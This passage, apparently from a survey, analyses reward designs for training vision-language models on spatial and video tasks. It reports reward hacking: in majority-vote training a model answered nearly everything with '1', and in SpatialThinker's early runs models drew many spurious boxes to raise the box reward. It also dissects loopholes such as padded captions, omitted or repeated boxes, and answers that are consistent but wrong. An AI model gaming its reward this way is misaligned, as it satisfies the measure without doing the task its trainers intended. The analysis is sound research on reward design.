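The last step is a gain of six questions. For a score near 55% on 101 questions, the standard error is about five percentage points. Training length alone also moved the results by more than this: in a separate comparison, checkpoints saved at different steps scored between 42.57% and 50.50%, a range of eight questions. The gain also depends on the size of the penalty. Wang and Ling report 52.32% with $\eta=0$, 51.49% with $\eta=2$ and 47.52% with $\eta=10$, so only $\eta=1$ beat having no penalty. (The figure of 52.32% does not match any whole number of questions out of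 101.)

Q-Spatial++ is also an odd test of whether mirroring helps, because mirroring an image does not change the distances in it. Wang and Ling suggest that learning that distances stay the same may help a model estimate them. On a broader test of 3,120 questions from the same source as the training data, Spatial-GRPO raised accuracy only from 60.35% to 60.77%, as judged by GPT-4o.

The untrained model got 49 questions right when it answered directly but only 22 when told to think first. Much of the rise from 22 to 59 therefore just made up for a prompt that the model handled badly. The format reward alone, which contains no information about distances, recovered 12 questions.

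In the run trained only on Sentence-BERT similarity, that similarity fell from 66.17 to 16.14 on the broader test, although GPT-4o judged more of the answers correct. Wang and Ling attribute the drop to the measure's sensitivity to surface wording, but this does not explain why the score fell when the model was trained to raise it. BLEU-1, which counts shared words, fell to 0.00 in the same run. The same two values, 16.14 and 0.00, also appear in the paper for a different model, SpaceThinker, so a copying error is possible.

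### Letting the model vote

Other researchers do train without reference answers, by building the reward from the model's own outputs. The simplest method is a majority vote: sample many answers to a question, treat the most common one as correct, and reward every answer that matches it. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, write the reward as

$$r(x,y)=\mathbb{1}\left[\text{ans}(y)=\text{maj}(Y)\right]$$

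where $\text{ans}(y)$ is the final answer in response $y$ to question $x$, and $\text{maj}(Y)$ is the most common answer in the sample. They show what this does under the usual objective with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. If the policy gives the winning answer with probability $p$, fully optimising against that vote would raise the probability to

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

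Suppose a model answers "left" 40% of the time, "right" 35% and "behind" 25%. With $\beta=1$, successive rounds would raise "left" from 40% to 64%, 83% and 93%. Real updates move only part of the way each time, but He and colleagues prove that the model still ends up always giving the answer that won the first vote, whether or not it is correct. The proof assumes that the same answer keeps winning the vote and that each update makes it more likely.

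Taking more samples does not solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of error: the answer a model gives most often may be right but lose the vote by chance in a small sample, or it may be wrong. Larger samples reduce the first error, but when the most common answer is wrong, they make it more likely to win the vote. If a model answers a two-way question wrongly 55% of the time, the wrong answer wins the majority vote 62% of the time with nine samples and about 79% of the time with 65.

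He et al. trained a language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using voting among its answers as the reward. At first this worked as well as training on the correct answers, and sometimes better. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The many settings they tried mostly changed when this collapse came, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps.

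*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) traces one such collapse in the same model. By the end of training, the model answered almost every problem with "1". Its average reward had risen from 1.354 to 1.996, close to the maximum, while its accuracy had dropped from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose correct answer was 1. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also studies how a corrupted consensus reinforces errors. Once correct answers stop appearing in the samples, GRPO can no longer reinforce them.

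Training on majority answers is less likely to collapse when the training set is small. In He and colleagues' experiments, training remained stable for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. Voting also worked when they trained and tested on the same 40 problems from a mathematics competition. Scores on two competitions improved even after training on 32 problems for which almost all the majority answers were wrong, so an improvement does not show that the majority answers were right. He and colleagues think that training on so few problems changes the model only locally.

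*SpatialEvo* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) directly compares majority votes with computed answers on spatial questions. Its model writes and answers questions about scanned rooms, while a program rejects invalid questions and computes the correct answers from the scans. Training this way raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on VSI-Bench from 31.1% to 46.1%. When majority votes replaced the computed answers, the score was 18.8%, far below the score before training.

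Li and colleagues blame systematic errors, which voting turns into labels. Measurement tasks are especially vulnerable because if a model consistently underestimates distances, most of its votes will be too low. The damage was mostly confined to these tasks. On RealWorldQA, a test of everyday scenes, the model trained on votes scored 68.5%, slightly more than the 66.7% of the model trained on computed answers. Li and colleagues call their computed answers noise-free, which is hard to accept after *ReVSI*'s findings about scanned rooms. Even so, training on answers computed from imperfect scans led to much better results on VSI-Bench than training on votes.

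### Checking one answer against another

Taking a vote among a model's answers checks whether the model repeats itself. A stricter test changes the question in a way that has a known effect on the answer. For example, if a lamp is left of a sofa, it must be right of the sofa in the mirrored image, so a program can check whether the model's two answers are consistent without knowing where the lamp is.

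Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Interrogation*, train a model using only such checks and a reward for format. Their questions are true-or-false, such as whether object A is left of object B. They may flip or crop the image, swap the two objects in the question, or replace "left" with "right". Each change either preserves the correct answer or reverses it. If they flip the image, swap the objects and replace the word, the correct answer reverses three times, so the model's answers to the original and changed versions should differ. A pair of answers gets a reward of 1 if it has the expected relationship and 0 if it does not.

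GRPO needs a reward for each answer, but this check scores pairs of answers. Uscidda and colleagues therefore sample eight answers to each version of the question and pair them in the way that gives the lowest total reward. A model that guesses at random would get an average reward of 0.5 with random pairing but about 0.20 with this method.

As a smaller example, suppose the answers should differ, and the model answers the original question with three Trues and one False, and the changed question with one True and three Falses. The algorithm pairs True with True and False with False where it can, and those two pairs earn 0. The other two pairs each match a True from the original question with a False from the changed one, and earn 1. In the original group, two of the Trues get an advantage of +1, while the third True and the False get −1. On balance, training favours True for the original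 question and False for the changed one, whether or not those answers are correct.

The check does catch one kind of error that a majority vote would reinforce. If the model answers True three times and False once for each version, the algorithm can pair every answer with an identical one from the other version. Every pair then earns 0, so the group provides no training signal. Separate majority votes would have pushed both answers towards True, although the two versions cannot both be true.

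Training on consistency produced most of the improvement that training on correct answers did. Averaged over four tasks (left or right, depth, size and relative distance) in indoor scenes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B started at 63.4% and reached 76.8% with consistency and 79.6% with correct answers. On matching tasks in outdoor driving scenes, which neither model saw in training, consistency gained 14.7 points and correct answers gained 15.6. In a run on all four tasks together, training on consistency reached 83.8%, below the 86.5% for correct labels but above the 82.6% when a random 20% of the labels were false.

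Uscidda and colleagues still used 3D annotations to choose the questions. They kept only clearly visible objects and pairs far enough apart for the answer to be unambiguous. The reward didn't use the correct answers, but the method might do less well on unfiltered photographs, where more questions would be ambiguous.

A model can also be consistent and wrong. It earns the full reward if it always confuses left with right, or if it assumes that the lower object in a picture is closer to the camera. The second rule passes because a horizontal flip doesn't change which object is lower, and swapping the objects reverses the answer as expected. Uscidda and colleagues print a response from before training in which the model uses this rule and gets the answer wrong.

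Consistency is therefore useful only if consistent answers are usually correct. Suppose a model answers each version of a true-or-false question correctly with probability $p$, and its errors on the two versions are independent. The share of consistent pairs that are correct is then

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

At 63.4% accuracy, the starting average in Uscidda and colleagues' experiment, this probability is 75%. It falls to 50% at 50% accuracy and to 31% at 40% accuracy. Agreement is less informative when the same error persists across both versions. *TTRSD* (2026), which trains VLMs on votes pooled across several views, lists such shared errors as a limitation.

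The consistency check is weaker still for numbers. Uscidda and colleagues also trained models on counting questions with answers from 2 to 5. Every change they made to the image or question left the correct count the same, so a model could earn the full consistency reward by always answering "3". On a measure that gives partial credit, they report scores of 68.3% for the model trained with the consistency reward and 68.8% for the one trained with correct answers. If the four counts were equally common, always answering "3" would score 71%, so these results do not show that either model learned to count.

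### When consistent answers are mostly wrong

In *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agreement between answers is misleading. Their method, SAGE, adds a bonus for consistency to the usual reward for correct answers. It applies changes such as flips, rotations, rewordings and reordered options to a mix of video and spatial questions.

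| Training | Consistent pairs | Both correct | Consistent but wrong | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 24.1% | 37.3% | 43.8 |
| GRPO on the original questions | 62.3% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 47.7 |
| Bonus for any consistent pair | 81.1% | 38.4% | 42.7% | 49.4 |
| Full SAGE | 75.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 52.9 |

Before training, most of the model's consistent pairs were wrong, which chance cannot easily explain. The model answered roughly 43% of individual questions correctly. If its errors had been independent and spread evenly over three wrong options, only about 11% of pairs would have been consistent but wrong. The actual figure was 37.3%, so the model must often have made the same mistake on both versions.

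Rewarding any consistent pair produced the most consistent model, but also the most pairs that were consistent but wrong. The share of pairs with both answers correct also rose, but accuracy improved less than with full SAGE, which gives the bonus only when the answers are correct. Making one part of a reward depend on another condition in this way is called gating. Full SAGE also adapts its choice of changes during training, while the ungated run used a fixed set, so gating may not explain the whole difference.

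The gate requires the correct answer. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) avoids consistently wrong solutions in a similar way, by weighting the update for each view by the model's probability of success on the other. If the model nearly always fails on one view, a correct answer on the other has little effect on the update. But the training program still needs a reference answer to determine whether the model succeeded.

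## What happens when a model is rewarded for box overlap and recall?

SAGE's gate needs a stored answer to each question, but many datasets also record where the answer comes from. Annotators have drawn boxes around objects in photographs, marked when events start and end in videos, and written descriptions of what happens. With these annotations, a trainer can reward a model for finding the right object or moment as well as for answering correctly. The reward usually measures overlap for boxes and time spans, and often recall for lists of objects or events, which is the share of the reference items that the model's output includes.

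### Overlap

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose an annotator's box around a lamp is 200 pixels wide and 200 high, and the model draws a box of the same size 100 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 20,000 pixels and together cover 60,000, so the IoU is 0.33. Drawing a huge box to be sure of including the lamp does not help, because it increases the total area the two boxes cover. A box around an entire 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image would score 0.04.

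For time spans, IoU uses durations instead of areas. *VideoChat-R1* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a man who lets go of a steering wheel. The annotated span runs from 6.1 to 18.3 seconds, and a fine-tuned model answered 9.8 to 32.6. The spans share 8.5 seconds and together cover 26.5, so the IoU is 0.32.

As a training signal, IoU has a drawback: it is 0 for every box that misses, whether by ten pixels or by the width of the image. If all the boxes in a group miss, GRPO learns nothing from them. Complete IoU (CIoU), which Zheng and colleagues developed for object detection in 2020, adds penalties that still vary when the boxes do not touch:

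$$\text{CIoU}=\text{IoU}-\frac{d^2}{c^2}-\alpha v$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the centres of the two boxes, and $c$ is the diagonal of the smallest box that would enclose both. The term $\alpha v$ penalises a difference in proportions and is 0 when the boxes have the same shape. For the lamp, the scores are:

| Predicted box | IoU | CIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 1 | 1 |
| 100 pixels too far right | 0.33 | 0.26 |
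| 250 pixels too far right | 0 | −0.26 |
| 600 pixels too far right | 0 | −0.53 |

With CIoU, the nearest miss in a group gets the highest advantage, so the policy can learn which way to move.

### Recall

A description of a video has no box to compare. Li and colleagues use a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to split the reference description and the model's caption into lists of events. It then judges which of the reference events the caption supports, and the reward is

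$$R_{\text{recall}}=\frac{\text{reference events that the caption supports}}{\text{all reference events}}$$

The number of other events the caption mentions does not affect the result of this formula. Suppose the reference lists four events. One caption gives three events, all correct, and another gives twelve, four of them correct. Precision is the share of the caption's events that are correct, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

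| Caption | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three events, three correct | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Twelve events, four correct | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

A reward for recall alone favours the second caption, with its eight invented events. Adding an event to a caption can raise its recall and will rarely lower it, so the model's safest policy is to include more events.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 1,000 videos with a reward for recall, which gives a model an incentive to pad its captions. On Dream-1k, a captioning benchmark, recall rose from 27.9% to 33.1%, but precision rose more, from 33.8% to 45.4%. SFT on the same task raised recall to 30.2% and lowered precision to 32.6%. Li and colleagues were surprised, because they considered their reward "not entirely rigorous and reasonable". The small training set and a KL penalty may have limited how far the policy could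 drift towards padding, so a longer run could turn out differently.

### Rewarding time spans and tracked objects

*VideoChat-R1* is almost certainly the work by "Li et al." that Yu and colleagues credit with IoU and recall rewards, since it uses both and appears in their survey's reference list. It applies GRPO to several video tasks, each with its own combination of rewards. Every combination includes a format reward. (The printed equation gives 1 to responses in the wrong format and 0 to those in the right one, presumably by mistake. *DeepVideo-R1* (2025), which uses the same IoU reward for time spans, has it the other way round.)

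| Task | Reward, besides format | Training examples | Measure | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find when an event happens | IoU | 5,338 | Mean IoU | 29.0 | 46.3 | 58.7 |
| Track an object | IoU | 9,335 | Mean overlap | 12.6 | 41.8 | 42.5 |
| Answer a multiple-choice question | Accuracy | 3,358 | Accuracy | 41.7 | 65.1 | 70.1 |
| Answer and give the time of the evidence | Accuracy + IoU | 3,358 | Accuracy | 59.5 | 64.8 | 68.7 |
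| | | | Mean IoU | 15.4 | 28.2 | 35.1 |
| Judge video quality | Accuracy | 200 | Accuracy | 70.7 | 71.7 | 72.6 |

The IoU reward was most useful for time spans. GRPO beat SFT by 12 points on videos like those in training. On ActivityNet, a different collection, GRPO raised the mean IoU from 21.1 to 31.9, while SFT lowered it to 20.6. SFT on time spans also left the model unable to answer the general video questions in VideoMME, whereas GRPO slightly improved its score there. For tracking, the two methods were nearly equal, and only 3.9% of results reached an overlap of 0.7 with either method.

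Part of the improvement in multiple-choice accuracy may come from learning how to respond. The untrained model scored 41.7% when asked only for an answer and 59.5% when also asked for a time span, so the lower score evidently understates its ability.

Training on one task did not always improve others. Training on tracking alone left the mean IoU for time spans almost unchanged at 28.7, but training on time spans raised tracking overlap from 12.6 to 27.8. *VideoChat-R1.5* (2025), a successor, also found that spatial data mainly helped with spatial tasks and temporal data with temporal ones. The final VideoChat-R1 model trained on time spans, tracking and questions with evidence together. It reached a mean IoU of 60.8 for time spans, an overlap of 43.8 for tracking and 70.6% accuracy on the questions.

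Rewarding a model for locating evidence can improve that step without improving the answer. When Li and colleagues rewarded only the answers to multiple-choice questions, the model reached 70.2% accuracy, and the time spans it gave as evidence had a mean IoU of 16.2. When they added the IoU reward, mean IoU rose to 35.1, but accuracy fell to 68.7%.

### Boxes inside the reasoning

In VideoChat-R1, the box or time span is part of the answer, whereas *SpatialThinker* (Batra, Tu and colleagues, 2025) rewards boxes that the model draws before it answers. The model's response has four parts: a description of the image, a scene graph, the reasoning and the chosen option. A scene graph lists objects, their boxes and the relations between the objects. For a question about a dog and a person, it might contain a box for each and the relation "dog, left of, person".

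The training questions are based on Visual Genome, a collection of photographs that people have annotated with objects, boxes and relations. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote multiple-choice questions from these annotations. For each question, a program cut the annotated graph down to the objects named in the question. The dataset, STVQA-7K, has 7,587 questions. The team trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on it, using GRPO with eight answers per question and no SFT beforehand.

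| Part of the reward | Weight | How a response earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.1 | All four parts are present and a program can read the scene graph |
| Count | 0.2 | The graph has the right number of objects and relations |
| Accuracy | 0.5 | The chosen option is correct |
| Spatial | 0.2 | The boxes overlap the annotated ones |

To score the boxes, the program first has to decide which predicted box corresponds to which annotated one. It uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. The cost of pairing two boxes is

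$$(1-\text{IoU})+2\,(1-\text{similarity of labels})$$

When the program forms the pairs, it gives a penalty of 1 to a box with the right label that misses its object entirely, and a penalty of 2 to a perfectly placed box with an unrelated label. Labels therefore affect the pairing more than position does. The spatial score $R_s$ is then the average CIoU of the pairs.

The count score $R_c$ is 70% for objects and 30% for relations. With $N$ objects predicted and $N^*$ expected, the object part is

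$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{|N-N^*|}{\max(N^*,1)}\right)$$

and the relation part has the same form. The whole reward is

$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{format valid}]\cdot\big(0.1R_f+0.2R_c+0.5R_a+\mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}]\cdot0.2R_s\big)$$

(The paper's definitions of the count and spatial scores already include their weights, and its total then applies them again. The version here applies them once.)

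The factor in front makes the reward zero for a response in the wrong format. The second condition gives credit for boxes only if the answer is correct. A wrong answer can therefore get at most 0.3, while a correct answer gets about 0.5 or more, even when its boxes miss and its counts are wrong.

### How the box reward went wrong

Batra and colleagues arrived at this design after simpler ones failed. They report accuracy on their validation questions as they added each part:

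| Reward | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Format and accuracy | 74.9% |
| + spatial reward | 23.7% |
| + count reward | 61.7% |
| + gate, and only question-relevant objects | 76.3% |
| + filtered data | 87.9% |

Adding a reward for accurate boxes cut the model's accuracy by 51 points, to 23.7%. That is about what a model would get by guessing, because each question has four options and the correct letter is spread evenly among them.

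The matching step explains how the models hacked the reward. The algorithm tries to match each annotated object to a predicted box that fits it well, and only matched pairs enter the average. If the annotations contain a dog and a person and the model draws ten boxes, the eight unmatched boxes do not lower the reward, and each extra box is another chance of a good match. The models learned to produce many boxes with varied coordinates, including boxes for objects that were not there. According to Batra and colleagues, this raised the spatial reward, but the clutter made the answers worse.

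The count reward discourages this strategy. The following example uses the final weights, though the early runs may have used others. Suppose the reference graph has two objects, and drawing ten boxes instead of two raises the average match from 0.3 to 0.7. The better match adds 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 to the reward. But the object count is now off by eight, which reduces the object part of the count score from 1 to 0 and subtracts 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so drawing two boxes gives a higher reward.

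Accuracy recovered to 61.7%, still well below where it started. Batra and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the reference graphs, which included every annotated object in the scene and so rewarded exhaustive descriptions. They then restricted the graphs to objects relevant to the question and added the gate. Accuracy rose to 76.3%, but the ablation cannot show how much each change contributed because they made both at once.

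After these repairs, the model scored only 1.4 points higher than one trained without any reward for boxes. With 692 questions in the final validation set, a score near 76% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. On this evidence, the team had made the box reward safe, but the gain was too small to show that the reward was useful.

The jump to 87.9% came from filtering the data, and it's hard to interpret. GPT-4o answered each question, and the team discarded the questions on which four attempts all disagreed with the stored answer. This left 6,895 training questions and 692 validation questions out of 10,000, so the filter changed the test as well as the training data. The paper does not say whether the earlier rows of the table used the unfiltered validation questions. If they did, part of the gain comes from an easier test.

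Other results in the paper suggest that most of the jump has little to do with boxes. On the filtered validation questions, the smaller model scored 86.7% and the larger one 87.1% after plain GRPO with only format and accuracy rewards. These scores are about 12 points above the first row of the ablation, which used the same two rewards.

Those results also provide better evidence for the box reward than the ablation does. On the filtered questions, models trained with the full reward scored 92.5% and 92.8%, almost 6 points above plain GRPO at both sizes. Batra and colleagues also report gains on outside benchmarks. However, a separate analysis in the paper reports a score of 84.7% for the larger model on what should be the same 692 questions. The paper does not explain this difference, which is larger than the gain attributed to the reward.

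### What a gate changes

Gating matters under GRPO even though boxes have a small weight in the reward, because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group. Suppose four responses to one question all have wrong answers, valid formats and correct counts, and their boxes have average CIoUs of 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Without a gate, the rewards are 0.46, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.34, and the advantages are +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. GRPO would reinforce the first response, including its wrong answer, as strongly as the only correct response in a group of four. With the gate, all four get 0.3, so the group provides no training signal.

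When all the answers in a group are correct, they all pass the gate, and only their boxes and counts determine which responses GRPO reinforces. An outcome reward would provide no signal for such a group. At 90% accuracy, at least 43% of groups of eight should be entirely correct, so the boxes supply a growing share of the training signal as the model improves. SpaceR's reward for drawing a map is also gated.

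SpatialThinker's gate doesn't cover the count reward, so in a group of wrong answers GRPO still favours the one with the best count. The count reward also falls to its minimum of 0 once the model draws twice as many boxes as expected, so further boxes don't reduce it. If the reference has two objects, drawing four boxes or forty loses the same 0.14 of reward.

A model can also raise its reward by leaving a box out. Suppose it places one of two expected boxes well, with a CIoU of 0.9, and the other badly, with a CIoU of 0.1. The average is 0.5, which earns 0.10. If the model omits the bad box, the average rises to 0.9 and earns 0.18, but the count score falls by 0.07. The model gains 0.01 by not reporting an object it struggled to find. There is no sign that the model learned to exploit this loophole, or the one for surplus boxes, during training. The count and spatial rewards both rise steadily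 in the published training curves.

The reward for relations depends only on how many there are, so a model could learn to write the expected number without learning to get them right. For the 692 validation questions, Batra and colleagues compared predicted and annotated graphs by dividing the number of items they shared by the number that appeared in either graph, the same ratio as IoU. The average was 0.96 for object names but only 0.32 for relations. The score for names is less impressive because the reference objects are the ones the question mentions.

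The model often answered correctly even when its relations were wrong. It answered 95.3% of questions correctly when its relations scored at least 0.5 on this measure, and 79.3% when they scored less. Batra and colleagues take this to mean that a faithful graph helps and that the model can often recover from a poor one. The difference could also arise because some images are easier, which would improve both the graph and the answer.

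### Other ways to pay for boxes

Chen, Uy and colleagues (2025), in *SpaceTools*, train a VLM to call other vision programs, such as depth estimators, and reward its final answer. When the answer consists of boxes, the reward is

$$R=\frac{m_1+m_2+\dots+m_N}{N},\qquad m_i=\max_k\,\text{IoU}(P_i,Q_k)$$

Here $P_i$ is a predicted box, $Q_k$ is a reference box, and $m_i$ is the best overlap of $P_i$ with any reference box. The main text does not define $N$, but the formula suggests it is the number of predicted boxes, which would make the reward the average of these best overlaps.

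Random extra boxes would lower this average, so generating large numbers of them, which ruined SpatialThinker's early runs, would not raise the reward. But the reward does not penalize missing boxes. If there are two objects and the model finds one with an IoU of 0.9 and the other with 0.5, it gets 0.7, but it would get 0.9 if it reported only the first. Repeating the better box also raises the reward, because several predicted boxes can match the same reference box: two copies of the first box and one of the second would score 0.77. Neither trick works when the question asks for a single box. Chen and colleagues do not test the box reward separately from the rest of their training, so it is unclear whether the loophole had any effect.

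Their reward for an object's 3D pose is stricter. The model has to give the image positions of the eight corners of a box around the object. The program computes the IoU of the outlines around the predicted and reference corners, and the reward is 0 unless there are exactly eight of each. A model therefore cannot gain by leaving out a corner it is unsure about or by adding extra ones.

*SpatialCORE* (Sultan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also takes the model's confidence into account. Its reference boxes come from Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects in an image from a short description, so people do not need to draw them. Of 262 boxes checked by hand, 251 were correct. This makes it possible to check 2D positions in ordinary photographs, but not distances or sizes in metres. The check also requires an object to find, and even among the 5,643 training examples with objects suitable for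 boxes, 71% received at least one usable reference box.

As in SpatialThinker, the program pairs predicted boxes with reference ones. The score $s$ for a pair is 80% overlap and 20% similarity of labels, multiplied by the detector's confidence in the reference box. What is new is a weight for the model's own confidence in the box it drew. The model writes each coordinate digit by digit, so the program can measure how spread out its probabilities were for each digit. From this it computes a confidence $C$, which is 1 if the model was certain of every digit and 0 if it was choosing at random. The matched pairs then earn the average of

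$$(0.1+0.9\,C)\,s$$

For a pair with a score of 0.6, a confidence of 0.2 gives 0.17 and a confidence of 0.9 gives 0.55. Low-confidence boxes receive little reward, but the policy could also raise its reward by increasing its confidence in the digits without moving the box.

The model's confidence became more informative after training. Before training, boxes with higher uncertainty tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of +0.38 between uncertainty and IoU. After training, the correlation was −0.42. Mean IoU was 0.77 for the least uncertain quarter of boxes and 0.36 for the most uncertain quarter. Confidence would not separate accurate boxes from inaccurate ones this well if the model had simply become certain of everything.

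The other half of the spatial reward is a form of recall. It scores each reference object by its best match among all the boxes the model drew, so leaving out an object lowers the reward. Extra boxes can raise this half but never lower it, just as extra events can raise the recall of a caption. Sultan and colleagues therefore subtract 0.3 for every unmatched box. A rise in IoU from 0.3 to 0.7 adds at most 0.32 to a pair's score, so a model that drew two unmatched boxes to get that rise would lose more than it gained.

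They also penalise responses with no boxes when there is something to find. In a test run without the initial SFT stage, the model stopped drawing boxes altogether and its spatial reward settled at 0.000. This is the opposite of the excess of boxes in SpatialThinker, but the same kind of incentive could explain it. If bad boxes reduce the reward and omitting boxes does not, a policy that is still poor at drawing them gets the most reward by omitting them. The penalty for omitting boxes would have pushed the reward below 0, so that run may not have included it.

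SpatialCORE's gate is softer than SpatialThinker's. When the answer is wrong, it cuts positive spatial rewards to 30% of their value instead of removing them, so that good boxes still get some credit. But in a group of wrong answers that differ only in their positive spatial rewards, GRPO's rescaling cancels the reduction. The soft gate makes a clear difference only in groups that mix right and wrong answers.

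On OmniSpatial, a broad test of spatial reasoning, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 43.9%, plain GRPO 45.9% and SpatialCORE 48.5%. Sultan and colleagues then removed, mislabelled or moved 40% of the reference boxes and trained the model again. The score fell to 46.7%, which beats plain GRPO by 0.8 points instead of 2.6. The gain therefore seems to depend on the accuracy of the boxes and not just on asking the model to draw them.

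The evidence for the individual parts is weaker. The full method scored 56.3% on one section of the test, compared with 52.3% without the confidence weight and 54.7% without the gate. The published percentages imply that this section has 300 questions, so the full method answered 12 more questions correctly than the version without the confidence weight and 5 more than the version without the gate. The standard error of each score is almost 3 percentage points.

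## Does rewarding a map of the room improve the answers?

A bounding box records where an object appears in a picture, but many spatial questions concern where it stands in the room. Two chairs that seem to touch in a photograph may be metres apart in depth. Some teams therefore train the model to sketch a floor plan while it reasons. They score the sketch with a map reward, which measures how well the model places objects on a grid of the room seen from above.

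### Cognitive maps

In psychology, a cognitive map is the mental layout that lets people remember where things are. Yang and colleagues used the idea in 2024 to test what a VLM retains from a video. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, then the best model on VSI-Bench, to give the position of each object's centre on a 10 by 10 grid. They counted the distance between two objects as correct if it was within one cell of the true distance. For objects close together, the model got 64% of distances right, and its accuracy fell sharply for objects further apart.

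They then tested whether a map helps the model decide which of several objects is closest to another:

| Map | 10 by 10 grid | 20 by 20 grid |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 56% | 54% |
| The true one | 66% | 78% |

Without a map, the model scored 46%, the same as its score on a sample with 50 questions of this type. Its own map therefore probably helped it answer five more questions correctly.

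A third of the answers were wrong even with the true map on the coarser grid. Rounding explains some of these errors. In a room 5 metres across, a cell is 50 cm wide, but some VSI-Bench questions have options that differ by little more than 15 cm. The grid also records the centres of objects, while the questions are about their nearest points, which makes a difference for a long sofa.

### How SpaceR scores a map

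Yang and colleagues only prompted a model that was already trained, whereas Ouyang and colleagues made the map part of SpaceR's training. For each scanned room, they use a program to project the centres of the annotated boxes onto a 10 by 10 grid, which gives the true map. In the prompt, they invite the model to write its own map as it reasons. In one response printed in the paper, to a question about which object is closest to a stove, the model puts the stove at (3, 2), the table at (3, 3), the refrigerator at (0, 3), the stool at (7, 4) and the television at (9, 3).

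The program measures how far each object is from its true position, divides by the grid's diagonal and subtracts the result from 1. The map reward is the average over all $N$ objects:

$$R_{\text{map}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{\sqrt{10^2+10^2}}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance in cells, and the diagonal is about 14.1. The formula does not specify how the program pairs three predicted chairs with three real ones.

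The full reward is

$$R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{task}}+R_{\text{length}}+\mathbb{1}[R_{\text{task}}=1]\,R_{\text{map}}$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is the score for the answer, and the last term is the gate, which gives a map no reward unless the answer gets full marks. Responses of 360 to 512 tokens get a length bonus, meant to discourage both too little and too much reasoning. The text limits this bonus to correct answers, but the printed formula adds it whether or not the answer is correct.

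### What the formula pays for

The map reward is generous. An object three cells from its true position, almost a third of the way across the room, still earns 1 − 3/14.1 = 0.79. If objects are spread evenly over the grid, some very poor maps do nearly as well:

| Map | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Every object three cells off | 0.79 |
| Every object in the centre | 0.73 |
| Every object in a random place | 0.63 |
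| A perfect map, turned by 90 degrees | 0.62 |

The last row is a problem because the paper gives no rule for how to orient the map. The true map presumably follows the axes of the scan, which the video does not show. A rotated map still gives the right answer to any question about distances or about what is to the left of someone facing the fridge, yet it earns a lower reward than a map that places all the furniture in the middle of the room.

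GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a high minimum map reward would do no harm if every response contained a map. But the map is optional, and a response without one presumably earns no map reward. If so, most of the incentive is to include a map, not to make it accurate, because a response with a correct answer gains 0.73 for a map with everything in the centre and at most another 0.27 for a perfect one.

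As with SpatialThinker's boxes, the map's accuracy matters most when every answer in a group is correct, and much less when the group mixes right and wrong answers. For example, in a group with two right answers, two wrong ones and equal length bonuses, right answers whose maps earn 0.95 and 0.73 get advantages of +1.12 and +0.88.

Numerical answers rarely qualify for the map reward, because SpaceR adds it only when the numerical reward is 1, which requires an error of at most 5%. For a true distance of 2.00 metres, an answer of 2.09 gets 1 plus the map reward, perhaps 1.8 in all, while 2.11 gets 0.9 and nothing for its map. Counts must be exact unless there are at least 20 objects. The map reward therefore mainly affects multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess also qualifies.

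### Training with and without the map

Ouyang and colleagues trained a second model without the map mechanism. The table also includes SpaceR's scores when it answers without reasoning or a map. SPAR-Bench is a test of more than 7,000 spatial questions.

| Test | Untrained | Trained without maps | SpaceR, answering directly | SpaceR, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 34.4 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 45.6 |
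| STI-Bench | 34.5 | 34.0 | 36.7 | 37.0 |
| SPAR-Bench | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.1 | 37.6 |

Adding maps to the training raised scores by 1.7 points on VSI-Bench, 3.0 on STI-Bench and 3.5 on SPAR-Bench. On the last two tests, the model trained without maps scored within half a point of the untrained model. Each score comes from one training run. VSI-Bench has about 5,000 questions, which gives a score there a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the gain on VSI-Bench is less convincing than the one on SPAR-Bench.

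The ablation removes the map from both training and testing, so it cannot separate the effect of rewarding the map from the effect of drawing one. It may also have removed the length bonus, which the paper introduces as part of the same mechanism.

When SpaceR answers directly, it draws no map but still keeps more than half of its lead over the mapless model on all three tests. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from something the model learned in training rather than from consulting a map during the test. It is unclear whether the model learned this from the reward for accurate maps or just from practice at drawing them.

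In both responses printed in the paper, the map records a conclusion that the model has already reached. One response states that the table is closest to the stove, and the other that there are at least three chairs, before the model "summarizes" the room as a map.

### Adding the relations between objects

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpaceEra++*, argue that SpaceR's reward scores each object separately and ignores the layout. They keep its coordinate reward and add one for relations. For each pair of objects, the program compares the predicted direction and distance from one to the other with the true ones:

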